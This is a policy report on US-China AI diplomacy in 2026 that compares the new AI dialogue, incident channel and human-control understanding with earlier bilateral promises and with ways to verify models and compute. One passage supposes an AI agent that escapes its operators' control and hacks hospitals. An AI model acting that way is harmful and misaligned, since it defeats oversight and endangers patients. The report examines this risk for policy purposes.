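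Military aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board the ship when officials checked the intelligence behind the operation and called it off.

CNN relied on four anonymous sources, and the Pentagon did not answer its questions. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), an AFP story, adds that Central Command, which is responsible for American forces in the region, had not immediately commented. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying. One source said the episode "almost started a war", which may be an exaggeration.

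An earlier case suggests that such a mistake can be serious and can happen without AI. In 1993 American officials accused a Chinese cargo ship, the *Yinhe*, of taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The ship was held up at sea for weeks until inspectors searched it in Saudi Arabia and found none. The United States refused to apologise. The affair caused lasting anger in China but no fighting. An armed boarding during a war would have been more dangerous, though it would not necessarily have led to a war with China.

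### The New York talks

Two days after CNN's report, on 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a Xinhua report in China Daily, is about trade except for its last sentence, which mentions AI but names no topics. According to Berkowitz, Bessent focused on creating a channel for AI incidents.

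The officials in New York were much more senior than those who had met in Geneva in 2024, and they could discuss AI and tariffs in the same talks, which gave each side more to offer the other. But none of the three ran an agency that tests AI models, and a dispute over tariffs could now interrupt the talks on AI.

### Washington, September 2026

Both governments published their terms on 26 September, after Xi's state visit. Xinhua printed the Chinese list in English, so readers can compare the wording of the two lists directly.

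| Subject | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

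The mention of benefits goes beyond the American wording at Woodside, which referred only to risk and safety. Under both texts, an American official could raise dangerous models and a Chinese official could raise access to technology. Both texts also refer to the "next" exchange, which implies that the two governments counted the New York talks as the first.

Setting a date was another improvement, because the second round promised in 2024 never had one. Bessent evidently read "by November" as allowing a date within November, since on 10 November he described the exchange as still to come.

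Neither text specifies a lead agency or the rank of the officials who should attend. The provisions on the channel are even shorter, and do not define an incident, set a time limit for reporting one or require the other side to reply. The 2015 annex on military crisis calls was far more detailed.

*Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (Korea Times, 2026), a story from the South Korean news agency Yonhap, and *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) both repeated the White House's statement that the two presidents had accepted the term "super intelligence". Chinese usage since then gives little sign of such an agreement. In November, *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (凤凰网, 2026), from the news site of the Hong Kong broadcaster Phoenix Television, put the Chinese translation of "super intelligence" in quotation marks and used the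 ordinary word for AI elsewhere. The name itself matters little, but this is a reason for caution when only Washington reports what Xi has accepted.

### Trump's reluctance to add guardrails

On the day of the summit, 24 September, Trump wrote on social media that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) took this to mean that he still opposed guardrails, or limits on how companies develop and use AI. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, reported that Trump also said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Xi said at the White House that the two countries should ensure AI's development "is always under human control".

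The two presidents differed partly in their wording. Xi's phrase named no model that China would stop building and no test that a Chinese company would have to pass. Trump could also agree to the incident channel without changing his mind, because a channel for reporting accidents does not limit what anyone may develop.

CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, though analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) credited the summit with launching the AI dialogue but listed technology competition among the questions it left unresolved.

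### What might count as an incident

The two texts leave much open, as the ship case shows. Bessent later said that either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models. On a plain reading, the ship case would qualify, because a chatbot used by an American analyst had given a false answer that almost caused an armed boarding.

It is harder to say when Washington should have called. Before anyone noticed the error, American officers believed the shipment was nuclear and would have had no reason to use a line for AI accidents. By the time they found the error, they had also stopped the operation, and the immediate danger was over. A call then would have revealed to Beijing that American agencies were intercepting signals connected with the ship, and that they had made a mistake China might never have discovered.

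The channel looks more useful for accidents that continue after someone has noticed them. If an AI agent run by an American company escaped its operators' control and began breaking into Chinese hospitals, Beijing might mistake the intrusions for a state attack. Washington would gain from sending a quick warning, which could prevent retaliation. But Chinese officials would have to believe the explanation, and each government has dismissed the other's statements about hacking for more than a decade.

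Bessent's description covers only warnings about a government's own models. In November he said "dangerous" Chinese models had played a part in cyberattacks, but under his description an American official would have to complain about those models some other way.

### Bessent's agenda for Shenzhen

On 10 November, nine days before the next summit, Bessent spoke in New York at the 60th anniversary dinner of the National Committee on US-China Relations, which the Chinese ambassador, Xie Feng, attended. According to The Straits Times, he said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the new dialogue, which was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in control of the technology. He also mentioned the direct channel for alerts about serious incidents.

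Testing was the most concrete part of this agenda. Officials could compare the dangerous abilities they test for, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, without sharing models or trade secrets. But the two countries approach testing differently. China's internet regulator requires a security assessment before companies offer chatbots to the public, though much of it concerns political and other forbidden content. No American federal law requires developers to test their models before release, so American officials would largely be describing what companies do voluntarily.

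The agenda was also modest because exchanging methods does not oblige either government to adopt the other's, or to hold back a model that fails. American officials had wanted something similar from the Geneva talks in 2024. Bessent told the audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries.

### The military understanding

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", a change from his position in September, but he gave no details. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions.

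AsiaOne quotes him giving more than one version of the promise. He said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" and that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Later in the interview, he said that no major military operation should be "launched without a human being involved".

The first version would be very hard to keep. The US Navy's Phalanx gun can detect an incoming missile and fire at it automatically once a sailor has switched it to that mode, because a person would be too slow. Chinese warships carry similar guns. If "any military decisions" included each shot, both navies would break the promise whenever they defended a ship this way. The other two versions avoid this problem by covering only major actions, but Bessent did not say what makes an action major. A raid on one building might not count, even though it could start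 a war if the building were in Taiwan.

The promise is broader than the one made in Lima in 2024, which covered only nuclear weapons. It is also weaker, because Lima called for human "control" over a decision and Bessent spoke of humans being "involved". The episode with the Chinese ship would easily have met his standard, since a human analyst asked the chatbot the question and humans prepared the boarding based on its answer. People also stopped the operation, but they did so because somebody went back to the evidence, which Bessent's wording does not require.

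Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks mentioned the agreement. Bessent was travelling with Trump and had led the American side of the talks on AI, so he was well placed to know what the presidents had discussed. He was also promoting the trip, and listed the agreement among its major achievements.

Most likely, the presidents did say something of the kind, but nobody negotiated a text. China had told the United Nations in 2025 that humans must bear final responsibility for military AI, so Xi could have agreed without changing Chinese policy. Defense Department policy already requires commanders to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. But if Xi merely nodded at something Trump said, Beijing could later deny having made a promise, and Washington would have no document to cite in reply.

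The understanding also came as the American military was relying more on AI. In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced a strategy for an "AI-first" force, in which AI would help with everything from planning campaigns to "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to striking it. According to Schuler's summary of the CNN report, different parts of the military and the intelligence agencies use different systems, and there is no single standard for checking AI output. Requiring a person to take part does little if that person has no reliable way to check the output.

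### New chip controls before the summit

On 16 November, three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. AsiaOne reported that the new restrictions also cover chips in data centres outside China where Chinese organisations can rent computing power. Chinese companies could previously get around the controls by renting chips in another country to train models, instead of importing them.

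Bessent said remote access "has been curtailed". The H200, which Trump had cleared for export after Busan, was still the most advanced chip that Chinese buyers could get with a licence. Bessent said they had ordered few because China was trying to build its own chip industry, which he thought was probably many years behind.

The cause may have been domestic, although the timing looks like a deliberate signal to Xi. That month, allegations of Chinese spying involving Nvidia's chief executive had caused an uproar in Washington, and the administration was under pressure to show that its controls worked. China's foreign ministry called the allegations groundless, and Bessent said they did not come up when the presidents met.

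Chip controls had helped end the 2024 talks, but the new ones did not disrupt the summit. Xi was the host and still wanted lower American tariffs, so he had good reason to go ahead. It is less certain that Beijing will be as tolerant when officials meet to discuss AI alone. China can expect less from such a meeting after the November measures, which show that Washington will tighten its controls during a dialogue as readily as before one.

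### The November exchange and the state of the channel

The two governments had promised an exchange on AI in or by November. As of early December 2026, it is unclear whether officials held it as a separate session. Bessent's speech suggested it would take place in Shenzhen, where the presidents did discuss AI. But AsiaOne's report of 21 November, which describes the results that Bessent wanted to publicise, does not mention a separate meeting on AI.

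The presidents' own conversation may be enough to satisfy the wording. Neither text specifies who must take part in an "exchange" or how long it must last, and a discussion on 19 November fits the timing in both. But it would be a poor substitute for the meeting Bessent had described, because Trump and Xi were unlikely to have compared methods for testing models in a meeting that also covered trade.

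The evidence about the channel is better, and it suggests that the channel was not ready in mid-November. On 10 November, more than six weeks after the Washington summit, Bessent was still speaking of an agreement to establish it. 凤凰网 describes it as something he hoped to build with the Chinese side. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), published on 17 November, found that public statements did not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, and that the two governments had not published a threshold for sending one. None of these accounts reports that the channel had been used.

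A ten-week delay is not a failure by the standard of earlier hotlines. Officials took about nine months just to agree on how the 2015 cybercrime hotline would work. The published terms of the AI channel set no deadline, so there is no basis yet for calling it late.

### What is left for Miami

Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. According to AsiaOne, they appear to have left two trade matters for that meeting. These are the future of the tariff truce and the final approval of tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction, which the two countries have been negotiating through a new Board of Trade. China's September list had already endorsed extending the results of the trade talks held in Kuala Lumpur just before Busan, so Beijing may regard the future of the truce as partly settled.

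The military crisis memorandum has also yet to be signed. Reuters does not list AI among the matters left for Miami, and neither of the September texts sets a date for any exchange after November.

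## What separated the promises that held from those that faded

The AI promises of 2026 are too recent to judge, so evidence about what makes such promises last has to come from older ones. The table compares those on seven features that might matter. It includes the 1998 promise on nuclear targeting and the drug talks promised at Woodside for comparison. It omits Xi's remark at Busan, which was not a commitment, and the military crisis memorandum, which nobody is known to have signed. A penalty counts as "in view" only if a government could expect a specific cost for breaking that promise.

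| Commitment | Precise wording | Could outsiders see a breach? | Penalty in view | Already wanted | Body with a calendar | Outlived the US president who made it | Quarrels over Taiwan or chips | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 science agreement | On terms, not on projects | Partly | Either side can let it lapse | By both | Joint commission, irregular | Yes | 2024 text leaves out critical technologies | In force, but joint work is shrinking |
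| 1998 presidential line | No duty to answer | Only in a crisis | None | More by Washington | None | Yes | None known | Exists; little help in 1999 or 2001 |
| 1998 maritime safety talks | On meetings, not on conduct | Yes | None | More by Washington | Yes | Yes | Suspended over Taiwan, 2022–24 | Meetings continue |
| 1998 nuclear targeting | Yes | No | None | By Washington | None | Yes | None known | No known breach |
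| 2008 defence line and 2015 crisis annex | Yes, reply within 24 hours | Only if one side reports it | None | More by Washington | Yearly review | Yes | Calls reportedly ignored over Taiwan, 2022 | Exists; China refused a call in 2023 |
| 2014 rules for encounters | Fairly | Yes, on film | Bad publicity | By both | Yearly review | Yes | Conduct followed the state of relations | Risky intercepts rose, then fell |
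| 2015 cyber pledge | On the act, not on proving its purpose | Partly | Sanctions, criminal charges | Partly by Beijing | Dialogue, at first twice a year | Restated in 2017 | Trade dispute from 2017 | Hacking stayed low for about two years |
| 2023 AI talks | No | Yes | None | Aims differed | None | No | Chip controls | One meeting |
| 2023 drug talks | Yes, specific requests | Partly | Tariffs, from 2025 | Partly by Beijing | Working group | After a break | Tariffs, not Taiwan or chips | New controls on chemicals |
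| 2024 nuclear statement | On the decision only | No | None | By both | None | Neither repeated nor disowned | None known | No known breach, no further steps |
| September 2026 AI dialogue and channel | A month, but no agency | Meetings, not alerts | None | Partly by both | No | Too early | New chip controls in November | Too early |
| November 2026 military understanding | No text | No | None | Apparently by both | None | Too early | Too early | Too early |

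Nobody knows of a breach of either nuclear promise, but of the older promises, these two are the hardest for outsiders to check. A simple count of kept and broken promises would therefore mislead.

### How much each promise required

The American legal scholars Chayes and Chayes argue in *On Compliance* (1993) that the most useful starting assumption is that governments generally keep their treaties. Officials have little time to reconsider whether each rule is worth following, so they normally follow it, and anybody in a ministry who wants to break it has to persuade colleagues. Long negotiations also tend to produce terms that each side can accept. They admit that nobody can measure compliance in general, and ask how one would weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait.

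In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) replied that a good record of compliance may only mean that governments avoid difficult promises. They imagine a school board member who goes to concerts after a cut in rehearsals, hears no more mistakes than at better-funded schools, and decides that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras may have switched to easier music, from Mahler to Haydn.

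An agreement's "depth" is how far it makes governments depart from what they would have done without it. As agreements get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the deal. In an example from Downs and colleagues, two countries each start with tariffs of 100 per cent, and either can respond to cheating by suspending the deal. The threat of a two-period suspension is enough to sustain a 5 per cent cut, but even the threat of ending the deal for good can't sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent. The figures depend on the model's assumptions, but the general point is that deeper promises need stronger penalties.

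Most of the promises in the table required little change. The United States had already adopted a broader policy on human control of nuclear weapons before the Lima meeting, and was aiming its missiles at the ocean before 1998. Promises to hold talks required only a few days' travel by some officials.

Of all the columns, the fit between a promise and what a government already wanted matches follow-through most closely. It is also the easiest to get wrong, because it is tempting to infer what a government wanted from what it later did. Any promise China kept would then count as one it had wanted to keep, which makes the argument circular. Chayes and Chayes raise the same objection to the claim that states keep treaties only when it suits them. Evidence from before the promise avoids this problem. For Lima, that evidence is the American policy of 2022, and for hacking, it is Xi's campaign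 against corruption, which had begun by early 2013.

Even a promise that a government wanted may not hold. In 2013 Xi himself proposed the rules for military encounters that the two countries adopted in 2014, yet risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft had risen sharply by 2022.

### Vague terms, weak control and slow change

Chayes and Chayes think that when a government falls short of a treaty, it is usually because the terms are ambiguous, the government lacks the capacity to carry them out, or the change takes time, and seldom because it deliberately decided to break the treaty.

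Promised meetings tended to take place when they had precise dates. The cybercrime dialogue met on schedule, while the second round of AI talks, due only "at an appropriate time", never took place. Precise rules about conduct seem to have had much less effect. The crisis annex has the most exact procedure of any commitment in the table, but China still declined Austin's call, as the text allows. The science agreement, by contrast, has lasted 47 years without requiring any particular project.

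The cyber pledge is precise about the forbidden act, but whether a government has broken it depends on what its officials knew and intended. In April 2018 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, found that this ambiguity made a breach hard to demonstrate, and that there was little evidence of Chinese intrusions that blatantly broke the pledge (CNAS 2018). That November Joyce said China was well beyond the pledge's limits. Both judgements could be right, since Joyce had access to secret evidence and seven months had passed.

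Ambiguity can also invite testing. Chayes and Chayes cite the 1972 treaty on missile defence, which required certain Soviet radars to be on the edge of the country. The Soviet Union put some up to 400 kilometres inland. The United States did not react, and some observers thought this encouraged Moscow to build the next one about 700 kilometres from the nearest border. Nobody has shown that China tested the pledge on purpose, but private firms reported doubtful cases from the first weeks, and Washington made no formal accusation until 2018.

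Lack of capacity is a weaker excuse for the hacking. Chayes and Chayes contrast a ban on nuclear tests, which any government can keep by not testing, with a limit on pollution, which depends on what power stations and drivers do. The pledge contains an obligation of each sort. A government can tell its own officers to stop stealing for companies, but it may not be able to stop every freelance hacker. Stopping APT10, which allegedly worked with a regional office of the MSS, is much closer to the first sort. The time needed for change could excuse the attempted break-ins that CrowdStrike reported in October 2015, but not thefts in 2018.

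Lack of capacity fits the AI talks better, because neither government had an agency that could both test advanced models and act on the results.

### Private security firms as monitors

The cyber pledge had no inspectors. Porter (2017) argued in *Private Sector Cyber Intelligence Could Be Key to Workable Cyber Arms Control*, an article for the national security law website Lawfare, that companies such as FireEye, where Porter worked, had done part of the inspectors' job. Hackers attack many victims and reuse tools, servers and people, Porter wrote, so patterns emerge that a single case would not reveal. This was a reply to critics who had expected the pledge to fail because nobody could prove who was behind a break-in. FireEye's customers included more than half of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies, and it had devices in more than 67 countries.

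Porter also cites an internal study by two FireEye analysts, Sarah Geary and Parnian Najafi, which found a "dramatic decrease" in Chinese hacking of Western genetic research after the pledge. Genetic research was a priority in China's five-year plan. The finding is better evidence than the overall count because China had a commercial motive in this field. But FireEye did not publish the full study.

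Porter's larger claim is that, by publishing evidence of a general decline, the companies may have kept a few ambiguous break-ins from dominating the debate in Washington. Such a debate would have made it harder for either government to stand by the deal. The claim is plausible for 2016 and 2017, and Trump's officials did restate the pledge in October 2017.

Porter had a commercial interest in the argument, because FireEye sold the kind of monitoring the article recommends. The article describes a "rapid drop-off" in theft after the agreement, but FireEye's own chart shows that most of the fall came before it. Daniel McWhorter, a FireEye vice-president, had told MIT Technology Review in 2016 that China could accept the agreement because it had "already changed direction".

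Porter also reports that by June 2017 FireEye had seen growing collection of business intelligence, "probably to aid Chinese competitors during negotiations". This looks very much like a breach, because the pledge covers confidential business information as well as designs. Porter still treated the record as encouraging, apparently because FireEye had not seen hackers steal clearly civilian technology. A private monitor decides what to count, and neither government has to accept its choice.

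Companies also choose whom to watch. *A tale of two cybers* argues that commercial reports concentrate on sophisticated attacks against prominent victims and neglect those against civil society groups that can't afford expensive protection. *The rise of responsible behavior*, a study by Yoffe, Matania and Sommer of how Western firms report on Western hackers, describes a balance between the firms' commercial interests and national security. The pledge also binds the United States, and American firms are unlikely to be the most energetic monitors of US compliance.

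Monitors may also be afraid to report what they find. In February 2026 the American company Palo Alto Networks reported that hackers had broken into government and infrastructure organisations in 37 countries, describing them only as a state-aligned group operating from Asia. According to a Reuters story in Insurance Journal (2026), two people familiar with the matter said that a draft had connected the group to Beijing, and that executives had softened it for fear of retaliation against staff in China or clients elsewhere. China had recently banned software from about 15 American and Israeli security companies, including Palo Alto. The company denied that the ban had influenced its wording. If the sources are right, the softer wording did not protect the company for long. In August China's internet regulator began reviewing its products on national security grounds, according to Hess (2026),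 in *China launches review of Palo Alto Networks*.

In the other well-documented case, making breaches visible did not stop them. American crews filmed dangerous Chinese intercepts for years, and the number still rose. Private monitoring probably made it easier for both governments to keep the cyber pledge while they wanted to. When restraint weakened, no company was publishing a data series that could have shown by how much.

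### Penalties and costly signals

Downs and colleagues doubt that exposure alone is enough, and their best example is oil tanker pollution. From 1954 to 1978, international rules limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, with little success. The rules then required separate tanks for ballast water, which inspectors could easily check, and ports could detain a ship that lacked the right certificate. A day's detention cost the operator about $20,000. Owners complied almost perfectly, although the new tanks were expensive and left less room for cargo.

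Among the American and Chinese promises, only the cyber pledge and the drug talks came with a specific penalty or reward. They are also the only two where hackers or companies measurably changed their behaviour around the time of the promise. In 2015 China could avoid sanctions over hacking by acting against it. In the drug talks, Washington took a Chinese police institute off its trade blacklist in 2023, and halved its fentanyl tariff in 2025 when China agreed to do more.

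Penalties fail to enforce a promise when keeping it would not end them. The US tariffs of 2018 were based on four complaints, only one of which was about hacking, so ending the hacking would probably not have lifted them. Criminal charges became more common after 2017, but the hackers charged in the main cases never stood trial, and theft continued.

The political scientist James Fearon asked how a leader can show other governments that a commitment is serious. As *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* explains, somebody who means it will accept a sacrifice that a bluffer would not. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguishes two ways of doing this. A leader can sink costs by spending money or moving troops beforehand, or tie hands by making a public commitment that would be embarrassing at home to abandon.

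A promise in a summit statement usually requires little sacrifice from a government and does not commit it in front of its own public. The drug talks were an exception, because Chinese authorities had already closed some chemical sellers by the first meeting. No government took a comparable step before the AI talks in Geneva. The cyber pledge is a less clear case. The Council on Foreign Relations noted reports that China had arrested some hackers before the summit, which could have been a sign that it was serious. But Beijing did not publicise the arrests, so they did not commit it in front of its own public. Outside experts also thought the people arrested had supplied malware to the Chinese military but did not work for it, so arresting them would have been a small sacrifice.

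Xi made a limited political concession by accepting the American distinction between commercial and government spying. Obama may have risked more, since American companies and Congress would notice if the theft continued. These concessions and risks fit the pledge's partial success. However, the maritime talks have outlasted many promises that required larger concessions, although neither government conceded anything in advance for the talks.

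### The 2015 pledge, stage by stage

The cyber pledge had nearly every feature in the table that might help a promise hold, so its overall outcome cannot show which ones mattered. But the features did not all begin and end at the same time, and the order in which they did helps show which ones mattered.

FireEye's count of active break-ins halved in 2014, when there was no pledge, sanctions order or dialogue. Neither an agreement's wording nor regular meetings can explain that drop, which leaves the criminal charges and Xi's campaign to discipline the army as the remaining explanations.

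By the second drop, in the summer of 2015, Obama had signed the sanctions order and officials were preparing for the summit. Kevin Mandia, who became FireEye's chief executive in 2016, attributed the decline to the combined effect of the charges, the threat of sanctions and the embarrassment caused by the company's 2013 report, according to Fortune (2016). Segal, writing a year after the summit, gave similar weight to American pressure and the changes inside China.

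From autumn 2015 until some time in 2017, almost every feature that might have helped the hacking agreement hold was present. The two governments had agreed on the text, ministers were meeting on schedule, and the Chinese police ministry reported in August 2016 that the hotline was working. Security firms were publishing evidence of restraint. American officials reminded their counterparts of the commitment "in every conversation", Suzanne Spaulding told MIT Technology Review. Hacking stayed low, but because these features were present together, it is impossible to tell from this period which of them mattered.

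The erosion that Joyce dated to late 2017 is more useful. The pledge's wording had not changed, the sanctions power still existed, security firms were still watching, and the two governments had just repeated the pledge at their dialogue. These conditions were evidently not enough to sustain the promise, though it might have failed sooner without them.

The United States also had a new president, its trade officials had opened the investigation that led to tariffs, and the MSS had probably taken over much of the hacking from the army. Poor relations with Trump would explain a wider decline in cooperation, and many other channels between the two countries did go unused in those years. But China thought the science agreement worth having, and the two governments renewed it in June 2018, during the tariff dispute.

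The transfer to the MSS suggests a different explanation, that the pledge forbade little that Xi wanted to keep doing. Greg Austin, a specialist on Chinese cyber policy, described the army's old method to MIT Technology Review as "vacuum cleaner" espionage. Hackers took everything and sorted it later, so a search for solar panel designs might also bring back price lists. Austin pointed out that about 400 Chinese companies could have used the SolarWorld files, so the intended customer is hard to identify. If some commercial theft was a by-product of sloppy spying, a more disciplined service would steal less without giving up anything important. A second CNAS article (2018) similarly concluded that the threat had been "transformed, not diminished".

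American pressure still mattered. Theft by Chinese soldiers became a problem for Xi partly because Americans exposed it. Michael Chertoff, a former homeland security secretary, guessed that the order from Beijing was to keep stealing what was worth stealing, but less obviously.

Pressure and Xi's own aims seem to have changed the hackers' behaviour, with the pledge recording the change and perhaps prolonging it. The clearest restraint was in the army, where Xi had his own reasons to impose it, though prosecutors later accused army officers of taking Equifax's database designs in 2017. APT10, which had ties to the MSS, apparently never stopped. This pattern favours Downs and colleagues over Chayes and Chayes, because ambiguity or weak capacity does not explain why Beijing kept the parts of the promise that required little and dropped the harder parts when it had less to lose by doing so.

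### Meetings, officials and new presidents

Chayes and Chayes better explain why meetings continue. They expect an established routine to carry on unless somebody argues for stopping it. The maritime talks, which the two countries' military bureaucracies have run since 1998, are the best example. The cybercrime dialogue and the drug working group also met repeatedly, but the AI talks, which had no standing body or date for another meeting, took place once.

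Attendance at meetings is weak evidence that governments are keeping their promises. Ministers praised the cybercrime dialogue while APT10 was moving through service providers' networks. An agreement can also survive with a weak body overseeing it, as the science agreement has, even though its commission has typically met half as often as it should. Working groups may also result from a commitment to cooperate rather than cause it, because governments are more likely to set them up on subjects they already intend to work on.

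Promises also depend on the people who made them. Chayes and Chayes cite an observation that for much of the first decade of GATT, the postwar trade agreement, its meetings resembled a reunion of the people who had drafted the rules, and many of those officials found violations personally embarrassing. Lynch and Johnson, who had set up the cybercrime dialogue, left office in January 2017, and the leading American delegates from Geneva left with Biden in 2025.

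A change of president alone rarely determined whether a promise held. The military talks, the science agreement and the telephone lines have lasted through several administrations because permanent organisations run them. Trump's first administration inherited the cyber pledge intact. The AI talks ended when Biden left, but they had stalled before the election, and the permanent bureaucracy had no routine to continue.

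Only three such handovers have happened since 2015, and each changed many policies at once. China has had the same leader throughout, so nobody knows whether a successor would keep Xi's promises.

### Taiwan and chips

The dispute over Taiwan has interrupted more of these commitments than any other. Beijing suspended military talks and drug cooperation over Taiwan in 2022, and arms control talks in 2024. It has mostly withheld cooperation that Washington wanted more than Beijing did. It did not suspend the cyber pledge over Taiwan, and doing so would have meant admitting that it had been hacking companies.

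Chip controls did similar damage to the AI talks, though not in every case. Biden and Xi agreed to the sentence about nuclear weapons in Lima while the controls were in force, and the Shenzhen summit went ahead three days after Washington tightened them. An outside dispute seems to end a commitment when Beijing already expects little from it, so it is hard to tell whether a promise faded because of the dispute or because Beijing had little interest in it.

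The May 2026 summit may have widened this exposure. In *Predictability Without Breakthrough*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Harding (2026) notes that both governments endorsed "strategic stability", but Washington made it conditional on fairness and reciprocity, while Beijing's conditions included respect for each side's core interests. Harding warns that Beijing could present American arms sales to Taiwan as a breach of this understanding and retaliate. Trump had called such sales a "very good negotiating chip", which suggests that Washington may also link them to its dealings with Beijing.

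Linking disputes can also help enforce a promise. Downs and colleagues cite the Kissinger years, when the United States and the Soviet Union made progress on one subject depend on behaviour in another. In 2025, the fentanyl tariffs first disrupted the drug talks but later helped win new Chinese controls.

### What so few cases cannot show

The table includes only cases that leaders or officials announced. Negotiators may have dropped harder promises that would have failed, and the two governments may have honored private understandings. The table therefore cannot be used to calculate a success rate for American and Chinese diplomacy on technology.

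There are also too many possible causes for so few cases. Seven features that are each present or absent can combine in 128 ways, and only ten of the commitments are old enough to judge. Those ten also aren't independent. Pelosi's visit disrupted several of them in the same week, so it counts as only one piece of evidence about Taiwan. Filling in the table also requires doubtful choices, such as whether Xi "already wanted" less hacking in 2014.

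The most useful missing evidence is a comparison with countries that had no pledge from China. If hacking fell as steeply there as in the United States, the cause was probably inside China. FireEye's monthly totals don't allow this comparison because they combine American and foreign victims.

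## What the record implies for agreements on AI

China and the United States are now discussing several kinds of AI promises, and the best guide to each is the older promise it most resembles.

### Matching AI promises to past cases

*Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) proposes protected categories of infrastructure and voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable attacks. This is close to a promise by the two governments not to use AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) to break into hospitals or power grids. Xiao is the deputy director of a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

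A rule against AI-enabled hacking of hospitals would resemble the 2015 pledge against commercial cyber theft, because victims can find a breach in their own networks and security firms can publish it. It could also avoid the pledge's main weakness, which was that a violation depended on what the thief meant to do with the stolen files. The hacker's intentions wouldn't matter under a rule about hospitals. But the words "AI-enabled" would make violations hard to establish, because a victim often can't tell whether a person or a program typed the commands. A rule against hacking hospitals by any means would be easier to check, though detection could still be slow. Volt Typhoon's hackers had been inside some American networks for at least five years before officials said so.

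A promise of human control resembles the 2024 nuclear statement, and outsiders would be just as unable to see a breach. Some Chinese scholars want to make that statement more specific. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, by the Beijing safety organisation Concordia AI, summarises their views. Sun Chenghao, also of Tsinghua, suggests bringing in the other nuclear powers and working out detailed methods for assessing risk, because a total ban on AI in nuclear command is unrealistic. MacCarthy and Schonander consider the 2024 statement a good model for AI talks, since neither government made its restraint depend on the other's. That is also its weakness, because a navy that wants faster weapons is unlikely to hold back for a promise it could break without anyone seeing.

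After the Beijing summit in May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a protocol to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as terrorists and criminals. The closest past case is the drug working group, in which Washington asked Beijing to act against private sellers. If thieves stole a company's model, officials in one country could send the suspects' names to the police in the other, who could act or refuse. The comparison fits open models badly, because anyone can download them. Almost all Chinese models are open, and no government can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. MacCarthy and Schonander warn that Beijing would see American pressure on open models as an attempt to hold back its industry, and they note that Washington does not restrict American ones.

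The planned exchange of testing methods resembles the cybercrime dialogue and the maritime safety talks, which officials held as long as they had a date and some work to do. The incident channel resembles the hotlines, which still exist but often went unanswered in a crisis.

None of the promises the two countries have made is comparable to a limit on training the most powerful models. The nearest case is their nuclear arms control talks, which stopped after one meeting in November 2023. Limits on training could make either government lose its lead over its main rival, so they would need a serious penalty for cheating and a reliable way to detect it. Most of the recent work on verification concerns these limits, which are the hardest case.

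### What outsiders can observe now

Open models are the easiest to check, because American testers can download a Chinese model and examine it without asking permission. Singer writes that Shanghai AI Lab, a Chinese research institute, has developed its own tests for extreme risks. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the results were similar to his company's. Two laboratories that test the same published model can compare results without trusting each other much.

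Little can be learned from published models about those that companies do not release. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software flaws and that it would not release the model publicly. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, the announcement was the turning point that led to new AI talks. By July about 150 organisations in 15 countries had joined Anthropic's programme for letting outsiders use Mythos for cyber defence. None was Chinese, and Anthropic had refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. Chinese officials were therefore preparing to discuss a model that their own experts could not test.

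Outside evaluators can examine unreleased models only if a developer or a government gives them access. The US government's testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has agreements to test leading American companies' models before release. China's internet regulator assesses Chinese models. Neither arrangement gives the other country's testers access. Singer wants the two governments to compare testing methods, but says they should not reveal how they try to make models disclose sensitive data.

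Data centres are harder to hide than models. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses figures from Epoch AI, a research group that estimates how many advanced AI chips exist and who owns them. Epoch traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to a company, but located only 15 per cent of the total in particular data centres. Sales records can show who owns a chip without showing where it is. Epoch looked only for large sites, so a wider search would locate more chips.

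Satellites can help find big data centres because these need distinctive cooling equipment. One program for classifying satellite images found every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts, enough power for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but missed the smaller ones. A hundred such chips fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. Koopmanschap and Barten think that even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape notice if a government hid it.

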